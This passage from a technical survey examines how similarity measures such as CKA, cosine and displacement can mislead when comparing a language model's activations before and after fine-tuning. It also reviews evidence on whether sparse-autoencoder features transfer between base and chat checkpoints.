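A large vector common to all tokens can make unrelated activations look alike. Write each activation as $m + e_i$, where $m$ is the mean and $e_i$ is the part specific to the token. If two checkpoints have the same mean but nothing in common in their token-specific parts, their cosine is still about

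$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert e\rVert^2}$$

If the mean is three times as long as the typical token-specific part, this gives a cosine similarity of 0.9. Two different tokens in the same model would also score about 0.9.

Centering removes the problem for cosines, as it already does for CKA, and *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a centered cosine next to CKA. Subtracting the base model's mean from both checkpoints' activations keeps any constant shift that fine-tuning added visible, whereas subtracting each checkpoint's own mean hides it. That shift matters for patching because a patch would carry it into the model that receives it.

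Centering also removes any activation that is the same for every text. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found a CKA near zero between the input and output of the first layer in models that begin every text with the same special token. The paper used only that token's activations, which were identical across texts at the layer's input, so centering reduced them to zero. In a language model where each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens, a fixed first token has the same activation in every prompt at every layer, so CKA computed on that position alone is meaningless throughout the network.

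The extreme coordinates that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in trained models also inflate CKA. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and is the same in both checkpoints, while 100 others have a variance of 0.01 each and are unrelated. Half of the total variance is then unrelated and the pooled displacement is 100%, but with plenty of samples, CKA is still $1/(1 + 100 \times 0.01^2)$, or 0.99.

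*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result with real activations. Ding and colleagues removed low-variance components from activations and found that CKA barely changed, even when simple classifiers trained on the activations became much less accurate. One remedy is to leave out the coordinates with the highest variance. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the top five before using CKA to compare a model's activations on clean and perturbed text.

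Individual tokens can dominate in the same way. In many language models the first token's vector is far longer than any other. In prompts of 100 tokens, for example, the first token's vector might have length 100 and be identical in both checkpoints, while the other 99 have length 1 and point in unrelated directions in the two checkpoints. The pooled displacement would then be only 14%, and CKA would be above 0.99, because nearly all the variance lies between first tokens and the rest. The plain average of the cosines would be 0.01, which reflects the mismatch in the other 99 tokens. Davari and colleagues cite a related finding by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. Excluding first tokens, or scoring them separately, avoids the problem.

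A more general check is to compute the score for mismatched tokens, pairing the base model's activation for one token with the fine-tuned model's activation for an unrelated one. A cosine of 0.96 for matched tokens is weak evidence of a shared basis if mismatched tokens score 0.95, and much stronger evidence if they score 0.10.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general procedure. They shuffle the pairing many times, take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

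$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

When $\tau$ is 0.90, a raw cosine of 0.96 becomes 0.6. The guarantee against false positives assumes that the samples are interchangeable. Tokens from the same document are not, so the shuffling has to account for how tokens are grouped. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since applied the procedure to all its similarity measures.

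Calibration by shuffling tests only whether two sets of activations are related at all, and a model and its fine-tuned version should pass that test easily. It also doesn't make CKA sensitive to rotation, so a rotated copy of a model still has a CKA of 1 with the original, however many times we shuffle.

### Why CKA needs many samples

CKA has a further source of inflation when there are few tokens and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared matrices of random numbers. The ordinary score approached its maximum as the number of columns grew, although the matrices had nothing to do with each other. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random vectors, each with $d$ dimensions, an approximation they quote gives an expected CKA of about

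$$\frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

CKA between two unrelated sets of random numbers with a width of 4,096 is 0.80 with 1,000 tokens and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than random numbers do, so the inflation should usually be smaller, but it can still determine a result. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings and shuffled the images so that they no longer matched. Ordinary CKA stayed the same for one type of recording and fell only slightly for the other.

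The cause is the diagonal of each table of dot products. A token's dot product with itself is always positive, so the diagonals agree even when nothing else does. The standard correction sets them to zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ as the uncentered tables after this step, and $\mathbf 1$ as a column of ones, it replaces $\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle$ with

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2} + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

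and treats the two terms under the fraction line of CKA in the same way. The result can fall slightly below zero. In Murphy and colleagues' tests it stayed at about zero for random and shuffled data. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses the zeroed diagonals in a version that works through the data in small batches, which avoids holding every activation in memory. Using more data also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models settled down at about 10,000 images.

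Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the correction itself underestimates CKA when researchers record only some of the coordinates. If activations spread evenly over 200 dimensions and we record 200 randomly chosen neurons from each of two perfectly aligned populations, the corrected score is about 0.5 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that removes most of this error. They were mainly concerned with brain recordings, where electrodes reach only a fraction of the neurons. With a language model we can record the whole stream, so the older correction is usually enough unless someone samples coordinates to save memory.

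Width affects CKNNA and other neighbor-based scores less. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated data, the expected overlap between two sets of $k$ nearest neighbors is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With 10 neighbors and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.01. They also warn against reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers, because the maximum rises with the number of pairs even when the models are unrelated. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same layers in the same order, so each layer can be compared directly with its counterpart.

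### How far CKA can fall without a change of basis

Most of these problems make scores too high, but Davari and colleagues show that CKA can also be far too low. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their positions relative to each other, and the cubes never overlapped, but CKA between the original and altered datasets quickly fell below 0.2.

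They repeated the test with an image classifier's activations for 10,000 pictures, moving one class's vectors without crossing a linear classifier's boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered sets fell to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier still labeled over 90% of each set correctly. Moving a single picture's vector far enough also made CKA collapse. This follows from their theorem that, as one of $n$ points moves away, CKA approaches a limit roughly proportional to $1/n$.

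Fine-tuning could plausibly cause such shifts. If training on conversations added a large constant vector at the token that opens a reply, CKA over all tokens could drop sharply even though every direction kept its meaning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* calls a low CKA "definitive evidence" that the relations among inputs have fundamentally changed. That claim is too strong if one distant vector can produce a low CKA.

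CKA can also be high between networks with different features. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained to classify images with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked completely different. They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers while keeping their outputs the same. One network's accuracy was 85.9% before the change and about 85.5% after it, whether the new pattern showed all layers as similar or was shaped like a Christmas tree.

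The last result has little bearing on ordinary pairs of checkpoints, because fine-tuning isn't normally done to manipulate CKA. Davari and colleagues write that some of the transformations they studied may not arise in many applications, and that they don't mean to discredit earlier work. They advise using several measures and preferring ones with a simple meaning, such as the error that remains after the best rotation. That error is useful here because we can compare it with the error of the identity map. If the rotation barely improves the fit, the basis has probably changed little along the high-variance directions. But Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes scores have the same bias as CKA when samples are few, so the comparison needs vectors that weren't used to fit the rotation.

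### A case where CKA and displacement disagree

Wu's study shows that the choice of measure can change which fine-tuned model looks closest to its base. Wu trained three versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model, to inflect words in seven languages, one language at a time. The first version stored the new material only in a built-in lookup table for short token sequences. For the second, Wu trained a single LoRA adapter across all seven languages. For the third, Wu trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

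Wu then ran all three on 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems that were not used in training. The table compares their activations with the original model's at the last prompt token, just before the output matrix converts activations into next-token scores.

| Method | Text | Relative displacement | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | Math | 26% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
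| Fresh adapters, merged | Math | 64% | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| One adapter throughout | Math | 97% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Lookup table only | Code | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fresh adapters, merged | Code | 35% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| One adapter throughout | Code | 39% | 0.93 | 0.90 |

CKA, displacement and cosine similarity all rank the methods the same way on code, but they differ on mathematics. The merged model is the least similar to the original when measured by CKA, while the single-adapter model is much further from the original than the merged model when measured by displacement or cosine similarity.

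The spread across problems suggests an explanation, though Wu didn't test it. On mathematics, the single-adapter model's activations moved by about the same amount for nearly every problem, with a median displacement of 98% and a 95th percentile of 105%. If much of that movement was one vector added to every problem's activations, centering would have removed it before CKA was computed. In the merged model, the median was 53% but the 95th percentile was 114%, so activations for some problems moved much further than for others. A minority of distant points could have lowered CKA, as in Davari and colleagues' tests.

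The sample is also small for CKA. With 128 problems and what appear to be 2,560 dimensions, the ordinary CKA score for unrelated random vectors would be about 0.95. A score of 0.13 is possible only because real activations are very unevenly spread, which again suggests that a few directions or problems dominate the score. Wu trained each version only once, so the ranking might change if the training were repeated.

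Wu treats CKA as a secondary measure because rotating the activations just before the output matrix would leave CKA at 1 but ruin the predictions. None of the three methods changed that matrix, so it still needed activations in the original coordinates. The same reasoning applies to patching, since the receiver's later layers also need activations in their original coordinates.

Performance doesn't follow CKA either. The merged model had the lowest CKA but solved 94 of the 128 mathematics problems, compared with 71 for the original model and 32 for the single-adapter model. Much of the difference came from how often the models gave a final answer that the grading software could read, so these counts are an imperfect measure of mathematical ability.

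Displacement on general text poorly predicted displacement on the new tasks. Wu also measured how far activations on each language's own prompts had moved since the model finished learning that language. The lookup table, which had been the most stable method on general text, had an average displacement of 39% on these prompts, compared with 38% for the single adapter and 30% for the merged ones. Across 18 combinations of language and method, this displacement correlated strongly with how much the model had forgotten (a rank correlation of 0.85). Displacement on the mathematics and programming problems didn't predict forgetting. A similarity score measured on Wikipedia paragraphs may therefore be of little use in predicting how a patch will behave on arithmetic prompts.

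Even on the right text, the amount of movement matters less than its direction. If $u_y$ and $u_c$ are the rows of the output matrix for two candidate tokens, moving the activation from $h$ to $h'$ changes the gap between their scores by exactly

$$(u_y - u_c)\cdot(h' - h)$$

Movement perpendicular to $u_y - u_c$ does not affect the choice between the two tokens. On the programming problems, the original model gave the correct first token the highest score in 60 cases. That token kept the top score in all 60 under every method, including the one that moved activations by 39%. On mathematics, the original model gave the correct first token the highest score in only 10 cases. The token lost the top score in 4 of them with the lookup table, 9 with the single adapter and all 10 with the merged adapters.

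## How far do activations move in real pairs of models?

Measured distances between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning range from a few percent of the activation vector's length to more than that length. Some of this variation comes from how much training the models had, and much of the rest probably comes from the choice of layer and token position.

### A small fine-tune, averaged over every token

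Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, so the "base" model could already hold a conversation. The model has 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions. Chopra trained all the weights at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each: MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests). The fourth, calling software tools, had only 50.

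After every 400 examples, Chopra ran 100 held-out texts from the same task through the model and compared its activations with the original model's, averaging over all tokens. Each cell in the table gives two cosines. The first compares the residual-stream vectors, and the second compares the feature activations that a fixed sparse autoencoder (SAE), trained on the original model, computes from those vectors.

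| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 400 | 0.997 / 0.909 | 0.993 / 0.924 | 0.971 / 0.740 |
| MultiNLI | 800 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.993 / 0.896 | 0.966 / 0.678 |
| MultiNLI | 1,200 | 0.996 / 0.893 | 0.992 / 0.872 | 0.963 / 0.637 |
| MultiNLI | 1,600 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.991 / 0.837 | 0.962 / 0.602 |
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
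| GSM8K | 400 | 0.998 / 0.927 | 0.995 / 0.934 | 0.975 / 0.793 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 400 | 0.999 / 0.932 | 0.997 / 0.914 | 0.984 / 0.762 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

If the vectors kept their lengths, the raw cosines after 2,000 examples mean that activations moved by roughly 6 to 9% of their length at layer 7 and 20 to 28% at layer 22. Most of this movement came early. On MultiNLI, layer 22 had moved by about 24% after 400 examples, and the tool-calling model had moved by about 22% after 50. This may be partly because Chopra used the full learning rate from the first step, rather than raising it gradually as is common.

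The feature cosines fell much further, and on MultiNLI they kept falling after the raw cosine had nearly leveled off. The paper's introduction gives the lowest value as 0.509, but its results table gives 0.557. Chopra concludes that the features changed a lot even though the raw activations stayed stable.

### How a small shift can switch features on and off

Each feature in these SAEs has a threshold. The autoencoder first computes a score $p_i = w_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i$ for feature $i$, where $h$ is the stream vector, $w_i$ is the direction the feature reads, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants. The feature's activation is then

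$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the threshold. A feature just above its threshold can therefore drop from a sizable value to zero after a tiny change in its score.

Suppose three features have a threshold of 5, and their scores are 10, 5.2 and 4.8 in the original model and 9.8, 4.8 and 5.1 in the fine-tuned one. No score changes by more than 0.4, and the cosine between the two sets of scores is 0.999. But the second feature switches off and the third switches on, so the activations are (10, 5.2, 0) and (9.8, 0, 5.1), and their cosine is only 0.79. The SAE used for the table has 262,144 features, so many could lie close to their thresholds on any given token.

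Thresholds may not be the main cause, however. The SAE subtracts the constant vector $b$ before encoding, which can remove much of what all tokens have in common, whereas the raw cosine includes that common part. Suppose the mean activation is three times as long as the part specific to each token, and fine-tuning changes only the token-specific part. A raw cosine of 0.96 then corresponds to a cosine of 0.60 between the token-specific parts, even with no features or thresholds involved. This is close to the 0.557 that Chopra found with the SAE. Chopra didn't report a centered cosine, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to features. It would also help to know how far the feature cosine falls after a random shift of the same length.

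Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a distance that accounts for the common part. They scale all vectors to the same length, then divide the squared displacement by the typical squared spread of the original model's activations across neutral prompts. A score of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another. In the example above, the score would be 0.8, so even with a raw cosine of 0.96, the shift can be nearly as large as the ordinary variation between prompts.

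Chopra also subtracted the average difference and found the directions along which the remaining differences varied most. The top direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33% at layer 22. Chopra takes this to mean that fine-tuning makes broad, simple changes early in the network and more varied ones later. However, a few tokens with very long vectors, such as the first token of each text, could produce the same pattern at layer 7, since even a small relative change to them would be large in absolute terms.

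Chopra's data don't support the conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers most. The conclusion is based on counts of 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the analysis kept the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction that stood out. The counts therefore show only that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By either cosine, the safety fine-tune moved layer 7 less than the other two 2,000-example fine-tunes did.

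### Late layers usually move most

Chopra's raw cosines fall with depth on every task, and larger studies mostly find the same pattern. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* trained all the weights of four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task, with roughly 10,000 to 36,000 training examples. CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models, computed over individual tokens, fell most in the last tenth of the network, apparently to about 0.7 to 0.9.

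According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), Merchant and colleagues (2020) had already found the same result in BERT, an earlier transformer that reads text in both directions at once. Fine-tuning BERT on a task mainly changed its top layers, as measured by CKA, and left the lower ones stable.

It also holds for some released models. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo 2 with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the network and rose above 12 in the last five layers. That distance is in absolute units, and activations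 can grow a lot toward the end of a network, so the jump overstates the relative change. Zhao and colleagues also averaged each text's token vectors before comparing them, so changes that differed from token to token could cancel out.

We should expect activations to move somewhat more in later layers even if fine-tuning changes every layer equally, because differences in the layers' outputs add up along the residual stream. In the three pairs for which Sharma and Trivedi report weight change by depth, 47 to 54% of the total change was in the second half of the network, which is close to an even split. But Zhao and colleagues found larger changes to the attention weights in the top layers, so accumulation doesn't fully explain the larger movement in later layers in their pairs.

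There are exceptions. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compares patterns of neuron activity before and after fine-tuning. The difference rose sharply in the final layers of Llama 3 models but went up and down with depth in Qwen2.5. In Phi-3.5, it spiked early, fell, climbed again and then dropped in the final layers. The difference was small at every layer in all three families.

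A change of training objective can also affect the lower layers more. Touchent and de la Clergerie continued pretraining ModernBERT models on medical text. They trained some models to fill in masked words throughout, as in the original pretraining, and trained others mostly to predict the next word before returning to masked words. In layers 0 to 7, the two kinds of model differed more than nine times as much as two masked-word models trained with different random seeds. Freezing those layers during the next-word phase removed the benefit of switching objectives, but freezing layers 8 to 14 preserved it. The experiment used billions of tokens and changed which words each position could attend to, so it is a much bigger intervention than ordinary fine-tuning.

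The two masked-word runs used different seeds but had the same starting point and the same data in the same order. Their overall CKA was still only about 0.50, compared with about 0.44 between next-word and masked-word runs. Without the seed comparison, a reader might attribute the whole difference between next-word and masked-word runs to the training objective. A study that compares a base model with a single fine-tuned version can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the seed.

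### Do the layers that move most matter most?

The researchers behind the layer-by-layer CKA study also estimated which parts of the fine-tuned models mattered for each task. They used edge attribution patching, where an edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. They corrupted each prompt, for example by masking the words that express sentiment, and recorded how the activations changed. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the importance is

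$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot \Delta a_{v,x}\big]\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the gap in score between the correct answer and its strongest rival, $\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}$ is how sensitive this gap is to the input of $v$, and $\Delta a_{v,x}$ is the change in that input caused by corrupting $u$. This is a linear estimate of what patching the edge would do.

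The 400 highest-scoring edges were enough to keep at least 90% of a model's performance. To check the linear estimate, the researchers patched those edges with activations from the corrupted prompts. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% when they patched 400 random edges.

The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, and these were not necessarily the layers that had changed most. The researchers conclude that the amount of change is only weakly correlated with causal importance. Their main comparison used changes in attention patterns rather than CKA, so it is indirect evidence about the late layers where CKA fell. It still suggests caution in choosing where to patch, because the distance between two checkpoints at a layer may not indicate how much the change there matters to the task.

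### Released chat models can be much further apart

Sharma and Trivedi measured much larger distances between base models and their released chat versions. The table shows the length of the difference between the two models' activations, divided by the length of the activation, at three depths. It also shows the cosine similarity between the differences for different prompts.

| Pair | Depth | Relative displacement | Cosine of the difference across prompts | Displacement without the shared shift |
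|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 25% | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 50% | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 75% | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 25% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 50% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 75% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

At 75% depth, the Llama models' activations have a displacement above 1.41, the value for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. The activations may point in opposing directions, but a large difference in length would also produce a displacement this large. In the Qwen pair, the displacement hardly changes with depth.

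The high cosines across prompts show that fine-tuning moved activations in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt. The last column gives estimates of the displacement that remains after removing this shared shift. If the cosine $c$ is an average over pairs of prompts and the differences have similar lengths, the shared shift accounts for a fraction $c$ of the squared displacement, so the remaining displacement is the original multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. These estimates range from 0.23 to 0.60, much closer to the 0.20 to 0.28 implied by Chopra's cosines at layer 22.

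Two models can differ by a constant shift and still share a basis, since the directions that distinguish one prompt from another can stay the same. The shift also seems to matter less than its size suggests. When Sharma and Trivedi moved the layer 10 activations of Llama-2's chat model toward the base model's by adding the average difference, the chat model still refused 94% of harmful requests, down from 97%.

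It's not clear what the shift represents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests whether the differences between base and chat versions of three small Qwen and Llama models reveal what the chat models were trained to do. Translating the differences into tokens, or using them to steer the model's output, worked no better than a baseline, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B that yielded seven Chinese tokens of uncertain relevance. Sharma and Trivedi report that the same work found the differences easy to read after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, so a large shift can be harder to interpret than a small one.

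### Why the measurements differ so much

The amount of training may explain part of this difference, but not all of it. Chopra used at most 2,000 examples and started from a model that had already learned to chat, while the pairs in Sharma and Trivedi's table span the whole change from a model that continues text to one that answers questions. But the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models were also full releases, and Zhao and colleagues still found a CKA above 0.98 through most of the largest model. CKA doesn't detect a constant shift, but the distance between the average activations was also small until the last few layers.

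Another likely cause is the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. Sharma and Trivedi formatted their safety prompts with the chat model's template. The chat model was trained to start answering after these tokens, but they may rarely have had that role in the base model's training data. A large difference in activations at these tokens would not be surprising, and it would be similar for every prompt because the template doesn't change.

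Blasi Núñez and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning affects such tokens. They took language models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) had trained to describe activations in words, and used them to work out what various fine-tuned models had been trained to do. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, among the tokens of the template and a standard system message. Activations there can't depend on the prompt, which comes later, so any change fine-tuning makes to them must be a constant shift.

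The choice of tokens could then account for much of the gap. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. Between the two checkpoints, the activations have a cosine of 0.99 at the first 95 tokens and 0.30 at the last five, which all come from the template. The average is 0.96, the same as Chopra's lowest value. For the same pair of models, the displacement at the last token alone would be 1.18 if the two activation vectors have equal length, almost the same as Llama-2's at half depth.

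Sharma and Trivedi don't specify which token positions their displacements come from. They may have used the last prompt token, since they specify it for another quantity in the same table, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Wu's small fine-tunes on word inflection provide a partial check. Their activations moved by 15 to 97% at the last prompt token, so small-scale training can produce large displacements there, but Wu's models and tasks differ too much from Chopra's for a direct comparison.

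The distance between two checkpoints also varies within a model's own answer and depends on which stage of training separates them. Dalton followed Olmo-3-7B through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. While the models read worked additions, Dalton compared the stages at layers 7, 15 and 23, at the ends of neighboring steps, the token just before a carried digit and the token just before the result of the step. The largest changes were at layer 23, on the token just before the carried digit. Activations also moved much further between the first and second stages than between the second and third.

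## Do features and directions found in one checkpoint work in the other?

Researchers can test whether a direction has kept its meaning by fitting it to one checkpoint and using it unchanged in the other. This is more direct than measuring the distance between the two models' activations, which can't show whether the meaning has changed. Researchers can test tens of thousands of directions at once with SAEs, or one at a time with steering vectors, which they add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior.

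### How to score a borrowed dictionary

An SAE rebuilds an activation from its feature activations $z_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. If we train an SAE on the base model and apply it to a fine-tuned model whose stream has rotated, it will read along the wrong directions and rebuild the wrong vector. McCann's separately trained Pythia models failed the test in this way.

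Researchers usually report two scores. Explained variance, in the form that *Aligned Training* (2026) gives, is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k \lVert h_k - \hat h_k\rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert h_k - \mu\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h_k$ is the reconstruction of activation $h_k$ and $\mu$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. The other score measures whether the model still works when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. If $H$ is the model's normal next-token loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ its loss with the activation set to zero, the recovered loss is

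$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H - H_0}$$

This score can be high even when an SAE noticeably harms the model, because it uses zeroing the residual stream as the baseline, which harms the model far more. At one layer of Mistral-7B-Instruct, zeroing raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.10 would still score 95%, although the model would typically give the correct next token about a third less probability.

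Neither score shows that features mean the same thing in both models. Suppose fine-tuning swapped the directions for plurals and past tense. The base SAE would reconstruct the new activations perfectly, since both directions are in its dictionary. Splicing wouldn't reveal the swap either, because the reconstruction goes back into the fine-tuned model, whose later layers expect the swapped directions. A neat swap is unlikely, but Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, describe a more general version of the problem. They analyze a linear autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ directions with the most variance and discards the rest. If $S$ is the extra error from using an old dictionary on a changed model, then

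$$\gamma\,\lVert \sin\Theta\rVert_F^2 \le S$$

where $\Theta$ holds the angles between the old and new best subspaces, and $\gamma$ is the gap in variance between the last direction kept and the first one discarded. A small error therefore rules out a large turn of the subspace, unless the gap is tiny. It puts no limit on rotation within the subspace, which leaves the error unchanged. Real SAEs are harder to fool, since they have to describe each activation with a few features, but a good score still says more about the space as a whole than about single features.

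Another reason for caution is that an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations well without having found the directions the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose feature directions were frozen at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones on standard measures, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

### Base-model dictionaries usually transfer

Kissane and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024. They trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, at a middle layer, and tried each SAE on the other version. On Mistral-7B, splicing the base SAE into the chat model gave almost the same loss as splicing in the chat model's own SAE, though the base SAE used more features per token. Qwen1.5-0.5B gave similar results, and chat SAEs also worked on base models. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues later set out to explain this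 finding in *Feature Drift* (2026).

The borrowed SAEs were very bad at reconstructing activations with unusually large norms, which occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly the special token that opens a text or, in Mistral, newlines. Errors on these tokens spread to the rest of the text, so the main comparisons left the tokens out. In Gemma v1 2B, the SAEs didn't transfer at all. Its base and chat weights differed by an unusually large amount, which would allow larger rotations, but the experiment didn't show whether the directions had rotated or the chat model had started using new ones.

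Further training fixed the problem with large norms. After training on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, the base SAE for Mistral-7B reconstructed them about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the SAE's features were still as interpretable after this training.

Gupte and colleagues later found that restoring an SAE's reconstruction doesn't always restore its features. They trained Pythia-160M for five rounds on text that the model itself had generated, and trained a control on the same amount of real text. The original SAE fitted the self-trained model worse with each round, relative to the control. Further SAE training closed most of the gap in explained variance, but predictions of a text's properties from the one, two or five most useful features remained less accurate than the control's. Predictions from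 all the features together were nearly unaffected, so the information remained but had spread over more features. Gemma-2-2B showed no such lasting loss. Its original SAE still fitted well at layer 5 but much worse at layer 19, where further training again restored the reconstruction. Training on a model's own output is harsher than most fine-tuning, and each result comes from a single training run.

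Galichin and colleagues replicated the basic transfer result on six newer pairs of models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the base models, allowed 100 active features per token, and tested layers at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the models' depth. On the base model, switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added only 2 to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 lost very little in either step. Galichin and colleagues suggest this may be because its base models had already trained on many conversations.

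Transfer worked well in the Gemma 2 models, so the earlier failure on Gemma v1 2B does not apply to the whole Gemma family. The good results at 75% depth extend the evidence beyond the middle layers, the only ones Kissane and colleagues had tested.

### Did the features change, or when they are active?

Galichin and colleagues think the simplest explanation for transfer, that fine-tuning hardly changes activations, is incomplete. They ran the same ordinary text through both versions of each model and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13 to 17% of the total, depending on depth. The base SAE still worked on these tokens. They propose that fine-tuning causes *feature drift*, in which the model keeps its existing features but activates them in different contexts or to different degrees.

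They support this with two measurements on the selected tokens. The explained ratio is the SAE's squared error on the chat activation divided by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either:

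$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{base} \cap f_{chat}|}{|f_{base} \cup f_{chat}|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active features ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

The explained ratio is less informative than it looks. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine below 0.9 means the squared distance is more than 20% of the squared length. An SAE that misses only 10% of the squared length will therefore always score below 0.5 on these tokens. The result still confirms that the SAE works on tokens whose activations changed a lot, which it wouldn't after a large rotation.

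A low intersection ratio then follows almost automatically. If an activation has turned by more than 26 degrees and the same dictionary can still describe it, the active features or their strengths must have changed. It is harder to say how many features should change without a baseline, such as the ratio after a random shift of the same size. Chopra's feature cosines also lack a baseline.

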